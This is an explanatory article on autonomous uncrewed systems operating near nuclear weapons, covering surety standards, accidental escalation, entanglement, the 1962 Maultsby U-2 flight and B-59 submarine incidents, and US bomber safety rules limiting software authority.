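# Autonomous systems near nuclear weapons: carrying, escorting and guarding warheads, and the limits on what machines may decide

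## Nuclear weapons, uncrewed systems and the ways a war can grow by accident

Autonomous systems near nuclear weapons are uncrewed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles that operate close to a nuclear warhead and run at least partly on their own software. A few would carry the warhead themselves. Others accompany the bombers and submarines that carry warheads, patrol storage sites, or approach an opponent's nuclear forces to watch or attack them. The topic draws on two older subjects, the engineering and discipline that prevent accidental nuclear detonations and the study of how small clashes become large wars. It is separate from the better-known debate about software in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, though a machine's mistake beside a warhead could leave leaders facing that decision.

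### Warheads, carriers and surety

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device. A delivery vehicle, such as a missile, takes it to the target, and a platform is the ship, submarine, aircraft or truck that holds the weapon until launch. A bomber that drops bombs is both a platform and a delivery vehicle. A nuclear-armed platform has nuclear weapons on board at the time. A dual-capable platform can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and an observer often cannot tell which it is carrying. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), a study of how states misjudge each other's weapons, found that every American, Russian and Chinese aircraft with a nuclear mission also had a conventional one. Seeing such a bomber therefore shows only that it may be carrying a nuclear weapon.

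Nuclear surety is the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe from accident, secure from theft and under authorised control. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards. A weapon that is in an accident or jettisoned from an aircraft must not produce a nuclear explosion. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without a proper order. No weapon may arm, launch or release inadvertently, in normal conditions or in any credible accident. Nobody may gain unauthorised physical or digital access to a weapon. The standards require that these events be prevented, but the document's glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance.

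The wording about digital means is new. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, said in the department's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. Under the 2024 instruction, the changes take effect only after the department and the armed services issue rules to carry them out.

In practice, surety means several successive barriers. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people, each able to spot a wrong act, whenever anyone handles a weapon. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming without the right code. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order to the laboratories and plants that build the warheads, requires a safeguard against every credible sequence of events that could end in an unintended detonation,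 and a second, independent safeguard in case the first fails. The order also requires that, for new and refurbished designs, the chance of a weapon detonating before it has received the signals that enable it not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident.

All these measures protect the weapon, but none of them deals with what an opponent may conclude from an incident near it. Two governments could put their missiles on alert after an aircraft carrying nuclear bombs is damaged, even if the bombs remain entirely safe.

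### Carrying, escorting, guarding, approaching

An uncrewed system can be near a nuclear weapon in four ways, and each brings its own kind of mistake.

An uncrewed system can carry the nuclear warhead itself. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A fault in such a vehicle directly involves the warhead, and after departure nobody is aboard to follow a two-person rule.

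An uncrewed aircraft might escort a crewed bomber carrying nuclear weapons, flying ahead to find enemy radars or draw enemy fire. Even if the escort carries no nuclear weapon, it can cause trouble, because an opponent who sees it shoot or stray across a border will interpret that act in light of the bomber behind it.

Autonomous systems that guard warheads work on the ground. A robot vehicle might patrol the fence around a weapons store, for instance, and its likely errors are missing a thief or harming a member of the garrison. Both are serious, but they happen inside the owner's territory, so an opponent has less reason to mistake them for an attack.

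The last case is the vehicle that approaches or attacks an opponent's weapons. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. A vehicle can also change roles during a mission. An escort that chases an intruder home is then approaching the other side's forces, even if its operator did not intend this at launch.

### Who decides, and when

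Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person's input at that moment. It varies by task, so the same drone may take off, navigate and land by itself while its operator decides every shot.

With a human in the loop, a person must select and authorise each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system can act unaided while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. On-the-loop supervision depends heavily on the radio link and on having enough time to intervene. If two aircraft will collide in three seconds and the operator needs five to see the danger and respond, the operator is out of the loop for that event, even if the manual classes them as on it. Supervisors are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

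Nuclear policy uses the phrase "human in the loop" in a different sense. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, Arms Control Association, 2024) explains that it has historically meant a person who checks what the warning and communication systems report, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision. A government can fully keep a promise to have a human in the loop in this sense and still let an escort drone decide for itself when to swerve or shoot.

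When communication fails completely, the vehicle follows its preprogrammed lost-link behaviour, which may be to circle, return home, land or carry on with the mission. The Arms Control Association wants binding rules requiring any autonomous weapon to switch itself off when it loses contact with its controllers. That would remove the danger of an unsupervised attack, but it leaves open the question of where an aircraft would come down.

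### From a collision to a nuclear alert

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in scale or violence. It is deliberate when a government wants the conflict to grow. It is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but the other side sees the act as more threatening than the government intended. It is accidental when it starts from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. These labels fit single steps better than whole wars, and one incident could involve all three types.

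Suppose that two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a limited conventional war. A sends a drone to watch an airfield where B keeps dual-capable bombers. Jamming cuts the drone's link to its operator. The software then either misjudges the path of a departing bomber, and the drone collides with it, or mistakes the bomber's flares for incoming fire, and the drone shoots and misses. Nobody in A's government ordered the collision or the shot, so the escalation is accidental so far.

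B has some wreckage and a radar track, but no pilot to question. A holds the records that might show a software fault, so B cannot tell whether an apology from A is true. B also has reason to be suspicious. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) point out in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that a navy can use uncrewed underwater vehicles more aggressively than crewed ones because no lives are at risk, and the same reasoning applies to uncrewed aircraft. The Arms Control Association warns that, under heightened alert, a state that suffers such an accident could take it at best for a limited escalatory step and at worst for the start of a large pre-emptive attack. The same pressure could build without any damage if that state mistakes a reconnaissance drone for an armed one.

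This is a nuclear matter because it involves B's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that B expects to survive an attack and to be able to fire in return. Such a force makes a crisis more stable, since a state that is sure it can retaliate has no need to fire early. Losing one bomber barely reduces the force, but B's leaders have to ask whether the drone was alone or whether others are already near B's missile launchers and submarines. Acton and colleagues report that Russia and China have come to fear a non-nuclear American strike on their nuclear forces, with missile defences ready to intercept whatever survived it. A government with that fear could explain the collision as the start of such a strike before any investigation begins.

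So B sends mobile missiles out of their garrisons and puts bombers on alert as a precaution. B means to protect its forces, but the same movements would precede a nuclear strike, and A cannot tell from satellite images which B intends. Here the escalation becomes inadvertent. A's commanders may now want to hit the launchers while they can still find them, and B may begin to think that it must use its weapons or lose them. The last step would be deliberate if B's leaders chose a limited nuclear strike to frighten A into backing down. Acton and colleagues consider it possible that Russia, in extreme circumstances, would respond to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear forces with such a strike, to make the United States back down.

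The middle of this chain of events has a precedent in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. Acton writes that this belief helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one. The end of the chain has no precedent, and he considers its likelihood extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to estimate.

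There are also reasons to expect escalation to stop short of nuclear use. SIPRI judges that large and varied arsenals will probably remain able to survive an attack in the near term, so fear of a disarming strike should be strongest in states with smaller forces, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any reaction. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to Ukraine's deliberate drone strikes on its bomber bases, although its revised doctrine of November 2024 explicitly names uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to do so. This is evidence that such attacks do not easily trigger nuclear use, but it is weaker evidence about an accident between two nuclear powers, because Russia had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow the drones.

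### Entanglement

In the example, State A may not have known whether the bomber carried nuclear weapons. Such uncertainty usually arises because nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors, communications and vehicles, which is called entanglement. Acton and colleagues also use the word for the growing ability of non-nuclear weapons to threaten nuclear forces.

Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment and bases. Russia's Iskander system launches short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, and China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that accepts both. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also alert defences to conventional missiles, so an opponent who blinds them to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear attack. Some American and Russian ports host submarines with nuclear weapons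 alongside submarines without them. Russia's navy also puts both kinds of weapon on the same vessel, which Acton thinks can create ambiguity that is probably impossible to resolve.

Observers of such forces can mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative). Acton gives cases of both. In 1962 American intelligence spotted Soviet coastal-defence cruise missiles in Cuba and judged them conventional. The Soviet Union had shipped about eighty of them with nuclear warheads, and the American military based its invasion plans on the mistaken assessment. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a conventional show of resolve. The aircraft had lost their nuclear mission in 1994 and were later modified so that they could not carry nuclear weapons, but North Korea denounced one exercise as a "nuclear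 bomb dropping drill". It may have believed this or merely found it useful to say.

Better cameras would not solve this problem, because a drone's software can identify an aircraft's type perfectly and still have no information about what is in the bomb bay. When human analysts cannot tell whether a weapon is nuclear, Acton finds, leaders tend to assume that it is. Building that assumption into a drone that must decide whether to fire makes the drone more restrained, but the same assumption alarms a president who is trying to read an opponent's intentions.

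The doubt can also last much longer before launch than after it. Once a missile is in the air, its target has minutes to respond, but a bomber on alert or a launcher in the field may stay in view for hours or days, and a launcher even for weeks. Acton argues that the period before launch is more dangerous because a state has time for many responses short of nuclear use, so it is more likely to choose one. Drones that can loiter for long periods will do much of their work before launch.

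Some analysts dispute that shared vehicles are a danger. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has published an argument that dual-capable platforms strengthen deterrence, because an attacker cannot be sure how many nuclear targets it faces and may decide that hitting any of them is too risky. Leaders may well reason this way, but the argument relies on somebody deciding to hold back, and a threat cannot deter a software fault. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* makes the narrower objection that the main driver of miscalculation in the coming years will be command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, rather than shared bases or dual-capable weapons. If that ranking is right, a cyberattack on a communications satellite is more worrying than a drone over an airfield, though the drone is still a risk.

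### A heavier weight or a different rule

American safety practice already has two ways of handling the special danger of nuclear weapons. The Air Force (2020), in its instruction on nuclear surety, manages nuclear risk by the same general method as other risks. Staff estimate how likely a mishap is and how severe it would be, then assign a risk level. The four ordinary levels, from low to high, were too few, so the service added "very high", "extreme" and "existential". The Department of Energy instead requires a second independent safeguard for every credible accident, even where the first seems sufficient alone, and only a senior official may approve an operation without it.

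Both were written for people and hardware, but whoever programs an uncrewed vehicle faces a similar choice. Suppose an escort's software estimates a one in a hundred chance that an approaching aircraft is nuclear-armed, and the aircraft seems about to attack the crew the escort protects. One program would multiply the enormous harm of a nuclear incident by one in a hundred and fire if the benefit of firing was still greater. Another would hold fire or leave the decision to a person because a warhead might be aboard, regardless of that calculation. The historical incidents, current programmes and experiments bear on whether the presence of a nuclear weapon changes only the size of the stakes, as the first program assumes, or the kind of rule a machine should follow.

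## October 1962: nuclear-armed escort fighters and a hunted submarine

The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and sent its navy to block further deliveries. On Saturday 27 October, two encounters far from the missile sites nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons, although neither government wanted that. In one, American fighters carrying nuclear missiles flew out to meet a lost spy plane. In the other, American destroyers tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In both cases, a few people close to the weapons had to act on poor information, and a machine doing their job would have to do the same.

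### The lost U-2 and its escort

At 4 a.m. Washington time, Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska in a U-2, a single-seat spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet. He was flying to the North Pole and back to collect dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Dobbs's history *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) reconstructs the flight from official documents, interviews and Maultsby's unpublished journals. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and his compass was no help near the Pole. He turned back at a point he only thought was the Pole. At 11:59 a.m. he crossed the Soviet coast opposite Alaska, more than a thousand miles off course. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, but they could not climb above 60,000 feet.

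Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, were listening to Soviet air-defence radio and could plot both the U-2 and its pursuers. They did not tell Maultsby where he was, because a warning might have revealed the eavesdropping. Lieutenant Fred Okimoto, a navigator in Alaska, worked out Maultsby's rough position without the secret data. He saw dawn breaking outside his window and asked whether Maultsby could see the sunrise. Maultsby could not, so he had to be hundreds of miles to the west.

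Meanwhile an unknown voice, presumably Russian, was using Maultsby's call sign to direct him further into the Soviet Union. He challenged it with a code and got no reply. He was 300 miles inside Soviet territory when he picked up a radio station playing balalaika music, realized where he was and turned away from the station. At 1:28 p.m., with twelve minutes of fuel left, he switched off the engine and glided.

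When the Soviet fighters turned east, Strategic Air Command asked for protection of the U-2, and two F-102 fighters took off from Galena in western Alaska. According to HistoryNet, they were to guide Maultsby back and keep the Soviet aircraft out of American airspace. Both carried Falcon air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Earlier that week, technicians had replaced the squadron's conventional missiles with nuclear ones, which was standard procedure at a higher state of alert. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* reports that they made the change at DEFCON 3, the middle of the five American alert levels.

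The air force had adopted such missiles to stop Soviet bombers. Ray's *Nuclear Armament*, the Air Defense Command's internal history up to 1963, explains that nuclear weapons multiplied the command's ability to defeat a bomber attack many times over. The Genie, an unguided nuclear rocket on other American interceptors, barely needed aiming because its explosion destroyed anything within a mile. Dobbs writes that a single F-102 with a nuclear Falcon could destroy a fleet of bombers. The pilots now had to use the same aircraft to bring back one lost plane, and they had no smaller weapon.

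The technical safeguards on the interceptors' nuclear weapons dealt mainly with faults and mishandling. According to Ray, the weapons could not detonate at full power unless somebody deliberately took several separate actions in the right order, and the interceptors had separate launching circuits for them. Even so, Ray would not rule out an "accidental war". The only safeguard against a pilot who decided to fire on his own was the rule that the president alone could authorise nuclear use. Dobbs writes that an F-102 pilot could fire by pushing a few buttons and that nobody could override him, because he was alone in the cockpit. The aircraft apparently had no coded lock either.

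One of the two pilots, Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, was 26 and had only recently finished flight school. On the way up he wondered what he would do if he met Soviet fighters. Using a nuclear warhead was almost unthinkable, but not answering an attack went against his instincts as a pilot. Dobbs records no encounter with Soviet fighters. The F-102s found the U-2 gliding over Alaska and led it to an ice runway at Kotzebue, where Maultsby landed at 2:25 p.m.

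Nobody therefore knows what Schmutz would have done. The judgements that demonstrably helped were Maultsby's refusal to obey the strange voice and Okimoto's question about the sunrise, and the U-2's extra 10,000 feet of altitude probably mattered as much as either. The senior officials who could have reduced the danger did not know about it in time. According to National Security Archive (2008), a posting by an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, learned of the missing plane at 1:41 p.m. and President Kennedy at 1:45. By then Maultsby had left Soviet airspace, and another U-2 had set off for the Pole on the same route. Soviet commanders could not have known that the intruder carried only filter paper and sample bottles. The next day Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Kennedy that such a plane could easily pass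 for a nuclear bomber, which "might push us to a fateful step".

### B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines of the type NATO called Foxtrot had left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, gives the torpedo's yield as 15 kilotons, about that of the Hiroshima bomb, and its range as nineteen kilometres. The US Navy did not know these torpedoes existed. On 23 October McNamara told the navy to signal Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. Under the procedure it issued the next day, ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and a submarine that heard them should surface heading east. National Security Archive (2012) reports that Washington passed the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but that the submarine captains later said they never received it.

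The men inside B-59 experienced the signals as explosions against the hull. Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio-intercept team, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that the batteries were almost flat, most compartments were at 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting from carbon dioxide. The American charges were only the size of hand grenades, but they continued for about four hours, and Orlov compared the noise to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer.

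According to Orlov, the crisis came while the submarine was underwater. Valentin Savitsky, the captain, was exhausted and could not reach the General Staff in Moscow. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote among the three officers.

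Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced that night. National Security Archive (2022) summarises the account he gave the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in a 2012 interview. In it, Savitsky climbed onto the conning tower, mistook the American planes and searchlights for an attack, and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get back down because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and Savitsky's order never reached the torpedo officer.

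Arkhipov is known to have spoken publicly about that night only once, in Moscow in 1997. His account is less dramatic about Savitsky but describes rougher American behaviour. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that planes passed 20 to 30 metres above the tower and fired more than 300 cannon shells. On the first pass, a searchlight blinded the men on the bridge a second or more before the firing began, so Savitsky physically could not give an order. When he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov said that if Savitsky had dived by instinct after the first salvo, nobody below would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at them. "That is war," he added. He did not mention his own part, and referred to nuclear weapons only when quoting a newspaper headline he disliked.

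These accounts are hard to reconcile. Arkhipov was on the tower, but Orlov and Ketov were not, nor were two other B-59 officers whose later recollections the National Security Archive cites. The Archive takes the four accounts together as confirming that Savitsky called for the torpedo. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reported that the other submarine captains did not believe he would have given such an order, yet Ketov, who was one of those captains, described it ten years later. Drent warns that tall stories have influenced the veterans' memories. The brigade's draft report of December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59; the officers may have hidden it or thought it minor at the time. Savitsky probably gave some order about the torpedo in anger or fear, but it is far less certain that a launch was close.

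Even a firm order might have met resistance. A special officer travelled with each nuclear torpedo. In Burr and Blanton's retelling, the captain of another boat, B-130, tried to impress the political officer by ordering his torpedoes prepared. The nuclear torpedo's security officer objected that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. The captain then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, "because we would go up with it if we did". Orlov thought an accident among exhausted men and failing equipment was more likely than an unauthorised launch.

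The Americans above B-59 did not know about the nuclear torpedo, the missing message or the state of the crew, and Savitsky did not know whether his country was at war. Ketov credited Arkhipov's reading of the American signals, helped by a crowded stairway, with preventing the torpedo's use, while Arkhipov himself credited a few seconds of blindness.

### A machine in the same seats

Schmutz had to weigh his own life against the rule that nuclear weapons could not be launched without the president's order. An uncrewed F-102 programmed to follow that rule strictly could have held fire and been shot down, with the loss of one aircraft. Software could also have guarded against the strange voice on Maultsby's radio, since it can require a code from every caller without getting tired. But a commander who sends an escort to protect somebody would probably also have it programmed to shoot at attackers.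 If the escort carried only nuclear missiles, those two instructions would conflict, and the outcome would depend on which one the programmers ranked higher.

Okimoto's question is harder to reproduce in software. He used the sunrise to fix an aircraft's position because the normal methods had failed and he happened to look out of a window. Software could make the same inference, but its designers would have to allow for such improvisation, and an aircraft that improvises is harder to certify as safe.

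What a machine would have done on B-59 depends on the rule it followed, and the sources disagree about what the rule was. Drent finds it more credible that captains needed an order from the defence minister than that they could fire if attacked.

| Reported rule | What a machine would probably have done |
|---|---|
| Use the nuclear torpedo only on a special order from the Minister of Defence (Drent, citing the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi) | Hold fire, because no order came |
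| Use it if the Americans attack and hole the hull (oral instructions, according to the National Security Archive) | Hold fire, if it could tell battle damage from an ordinary leak |
| Use conventional weapons on orders or in case of an armed attack (written instructions, according to Arkhipov) | Possibly fire a conventional torpedo, if it classed the shells or charges as an attack |

Under the strictest rule, the machine does better than Savitsky. Heat, carbon dioxide and wounded pride would not affect it, and if it lost contact with Moscow it could not fire. The rule about a holed hull is less safe because the boats leaked. Arkhipov said that their seals often failed and let water in, so a program that detected explosions followed by flooding might have recorded a hit on the hull. The written rule is the most troubling, even though it covers only conventional weapons. Arkhipov said that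 everything depended on whether cannon fire from an aircraft counted as an armed attack. He could settle this by watching where the shells went, but a program that counted shots and measured distances could easily have got it wrong.

A blocked stairway or a few seconds of blindness gave the men on the tower time to look again, whereas a computer would have passed the order to the torpedo tube at once. Engineers can build in a delay, and probably should, but they have to decide on it before anyone knows which order will be mistaken.

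A government may also prefer the looser rule, which tells captains in advance that they may fire if hit. If a submarine can never fire without a message from home, an enemy who jams its radio can hunt it without fear of a nuclear reply. With people aboard, the instruction still has to be carried out by somebody who may doubt it. A machine would have no such check unless the same government had required one.

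People can also follow rules the way machines do. The technicians at Galena loaded nuclear missiles because the alert procedure required it, and another U-2 left Eielson for the Pole on schedule while the first was missing. The people at both bases seem to have done their jobs correctly.

### How much human restraint in 1962 can prove

The testimony about the B-59 is too thin to show that Arkhipov saved the world. He never claimed to have stopped a launch, and in Ketov's account he corrected a frightened colleague's mistake before anyone acted on the order. Yet people usually conclude from these events that a person must stay in control of the weapons because a person held back. When the B-59 story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported.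 Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) goes further in its headline, calling him the reason most people alive today exist.

For statistical reasons too, the record of survival cannot show that human restraint is reliable enough to trust with the next crisis. In a hypothetical series of ten crises, each outcome depends on one person's restraint. If people hold back in 99 cases out of 100, the chance that all ten end well is about 90 percent. If they hold back in only nine cases out of ten, it is still about 35 percent. Ten good outcomes are therefore less than three times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. The evidence is weaker still because a bad outcome might have left no historians to record it. This bias is only partial, since a nuclear exchange at sea might have stopped early and left plenty of witnesses.

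Secrecy distorts the sample further. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty years, and the US Air Force had still not published its investigation of Maultsby's flight in 2008. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet captains to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Some near misses are probably still unknown, as are the many times when an officer stayed calm and nothing worth recording happened.

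People also created both situations. American officers kept sending U-2s on routine flights to the North Pole during a nuclear alert, then withheld a lost pilot's position to protect a secret. Soviet leaders put nuclear torpedoes on submarines that could barely communicate with Moscow. Kennedy and his advisers discussed the signalling charges on 24 October, and his brother Robert wrote that those few minutes worried the president most, but the navy went ahead. A fair comparison of people and machines would need to count the crises people start as well as those they stop, and estimate how machines would have done under the same orders, but nobody has those numbers for 1962.

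The better argument from B-59 is for a second observer, which Schmutz did not have. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov helped because he was standing in a different place from Savitsky and had seen something Savitsky missed. Two copies of the same program, fed by the same sensors, would usually make the same mistake. A second person could share the captain's panic, but he would also see the situation for himself.

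## Why American nuclear bombers must carry a crew

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (Air Force Instruction 91-111, 2024) covers the B-2A and the B-52H, the bombers that now carry American nuclear weapons. It requires at least two qualified aircrew members to start the engines of a loaded bomber and at least two to be aboard while it taxis. The instruction does not explicitly forbid uncrewed nuclear bombers, but a loaded bomber without a crew could not reach the runway without breaking these rules.

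The Air Force wrote the instruction for crewed aircraft. Readers can only infer from its wording whether software or a crew on the ground could do the aircrew's work, and the answer differs from rule to rule.

### What the crew is there to do

The broadest requirement is the two-person rule, which applies to any operation involving a nuclear weapon unless a specific rule allows fewer people. Both people must know the safety and security requirements. Even when a tractor is towing a loaded bomber across the airfield, two qualified people must sit in the cockpit. The U.S. Air Force's older *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) said the purpose was to ensure that nobody could carry out an incorrect act on a weapon alone.

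This rule relies on people noticing a colleague's mistake and being willing to object. Software can do part of the job well, since it can compare every step with a checklist every time. But it will miss errors its designers did not anticipate, such as a technician following the checklist perfectly on the wrong weapon. A remote crew could watch through cameras, but Air Force practice suggests that watching from outside does not count. Under *AFI 91-104*, the guard at the entrance to a no-lone zone, an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon, could not form a pair with somebody inside it. An uncrewed aircraft does have nobody aboard who could tamper with the weapon in flight. The risk would come instead from the people who write its software and operate its controls, and they would have to work in pairs too.

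The crew consents to the use of a weapon by setting switches. A B-2 has two sets, one on the pilot's panel and one on the mission commander's. In each set, one switch allows the release system to unlock and the other allows prearming, an early and reversible step towards making the weapon ready to explode. Until the crew has authority to prepare the weapons, every switch stays off under a closed cover, with a safety wire and a seal that would show if anybody had touched it. The Air Force's design criteria for nuclear weapon systems require the controls to be physically apart, so that each crew member has to act independently (Department of the Air Force, 2023).

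A ground station could have the same switches, wires and seals. An intact seal there would prove only that nobody had touched that switch, so the aircraft would also have to reject forged radio commands. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) already requires the receiver to authenticate the sender when a signal that readies a weapon travels over the air. A remote crew could probably meet the consent rule in this way. If the link failed, however, the design criteria would require the aircraft to halt prearming and lock the weapon in place again as soon as consent disappeared. This is safe, but it would also allow an enemy to take a remotely operated nuclear bomber out of a war with a jammer.

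Ground crews may not load nuclear and conventional weapons on the same aircraft. Following this rule depends on people telling similar weapons apart, and the instruction also requires units to have a reliable way of distinguishing cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from those without. Software could easily enforce the ban if each weapon had an electronic identifier. Because loading happens on the ground, it makes no difference to the ban whether the bomber's crew is aboard or remote. A bomber on a nuclear mission therefore cannot carry conventional missiles to defend itself, so other aircraft, perhaps uncrewed, must do any shooting on its behalf.

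If the crew expects to lose the aircraft, it must disable the weapons, provided the aircraft can do this and there is time. The command disable feature puts critical parts of a weapon out of action without an explosion. On a strike mission the crew must also make the weapon safe and lock its permissive action link. Somebody therefore has to recognise that the aircraft is lost while there is still time to act, without giving up too early. Software may be quicker than a frightened pilot, and it stays aboard after the crew ejects, but it is vulnerable to false alarms. If a program disables the weapons whenever a crash looks likely, an opponent has a reason to make one look likely, for example by feeding the aircraft false positions. A remote crew is in the worst position, because whatever is destroying the aircraft may already have cut its connection to the aircraft.

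No crew may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A computer checks codes better than a person, and the permissive action link already does much of this checking. The design criteria require such a device to block any attempt to prearm or arm an aircraft's weapon until authorisation arrives through the command system. Aircraft designers may not rely on it to prevent accidents, however, because their safety calculations must assume that it has already been unlocked. An authentic order can still rest on a mistake. Unlike a code check, two people in a cockpit may notice that the order makes no sense and ask for confirmation, although nothing in the bomber rules provides for this.

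"Safety rules will always apply, even during war," the U.S. Air Force instruction states. But it lets a commander depart from most of them in an emergency, which can include a hostile act, and report it afterwards. A crew may even jettison an unarmed weapon if it has to. Only two rules have no emergency exception: nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid order, and the United States must keep custody of its weapons until such an order transfers them to allied forces.

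The exceptions make the instruction harder to turn into software than its list of switches suggests. A program could follow the two absolute rules, but the definition of an emergency depends on an unexpected occurrence, and programmers cannot list all such occurrences in advance. A remote commander could decide whether an event was an emergency, but only while the communications link worked.

### What software may do beside a warhead

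Nuclear bombers already depend on software, and the Department of the Air Force's software manual gives that software more freedom to make a weapon safe than to ready or release one. Every signal that readies a weapon must begin with the action of an authorised human. Software may issue the final release command only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident, and it may then carry out the release automatically. A single human action must be enough to withdraw consent. Software may also make a weapon safe without being asked, for instance after it detects a fault.

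As an example of a design to avoid, the manual describes a system that automatically prearms a weapon unless the operator throws a switch. In the terms used for conventional weapons, the operator would be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", able to stop the action but not required to approve it. Some militaries accept such supervision for air-defence guns, but it would conflict with American design rules for warheads.

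The Air Force checks code in a way similar to the two-person rule. For the most sensitive software, a second organisation with its own management, money and technical staff writes tests that look for sabotage and hides them from the developers. The developers must use methods such as blind purchases to obtain the tools that translate their code, so that a supplier cannot know its product will help to build a nuclear weapon system.

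Nuclear software may not change its own instructions, and the parts that cancel a command or make a weapon safe may not run in an unpredictable order. A fixed program that a reviewer can read line by line fits these requirements. A neural network would be very hard to certify for any part in sending or cancelling such signals, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values. The manual has looser rules for software that only exchanges data with the weapon's own software, which may need only tests showing that a change has not disturbed it. An aircraft that flies itself is therefore easier to reconcile with the manual than one that makes decisions about its weapons. These details may change, since Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) shows staff working on a new version of the manual.

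### The accidents behind the rules

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village in southern Spain, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. The third bomb landed almost intact, and the fourth fell into the sea, where the US Navy took eighty days to recover it. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The crew ejected, and six of the seven men survived. The bomber crashed onto the sea ice, where the conventional explosive in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and spread plutonium.

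Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. Both bombers were on airborne alert, which kept armed aircraft aloft so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The United States ended the practice after the Thule crash. Today's instruction also requires planners to avoid populated areas as far as possible when a bomber flies with nuclear weapons. The crashes are weak evidence for the value of a crew, because the men could do nothing about the bombs after leaving the aircraft.

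In March 1968, seven weeks after the Thule crash, Carl Walske set numerical safety limits for new warheads. He chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the warheads. He limited the chance of premature detonation to one in a billion in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident, and the Department of Energy still applies both limits. If the conventional explosive began to detonate at a single point, as might happen in a crash or fire, the chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT could not exceed one in a million.

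If the eight bombs at Palomares and Thule had only just met the one-in-a-million limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion from at least one of them would have been about eight in a million. They were older than the criteria, so they may not have been that safe. The Department of the Air Force has since added limits for the aircraft. The chance that faults in a bomber will send a prearming signal must be below one in a million over its lifetime. The same limit applies to the chance that a weapon station will drop its weapon while locked. Once the crew has unlocked the station, the limit is one in a thousand for each unlocking.

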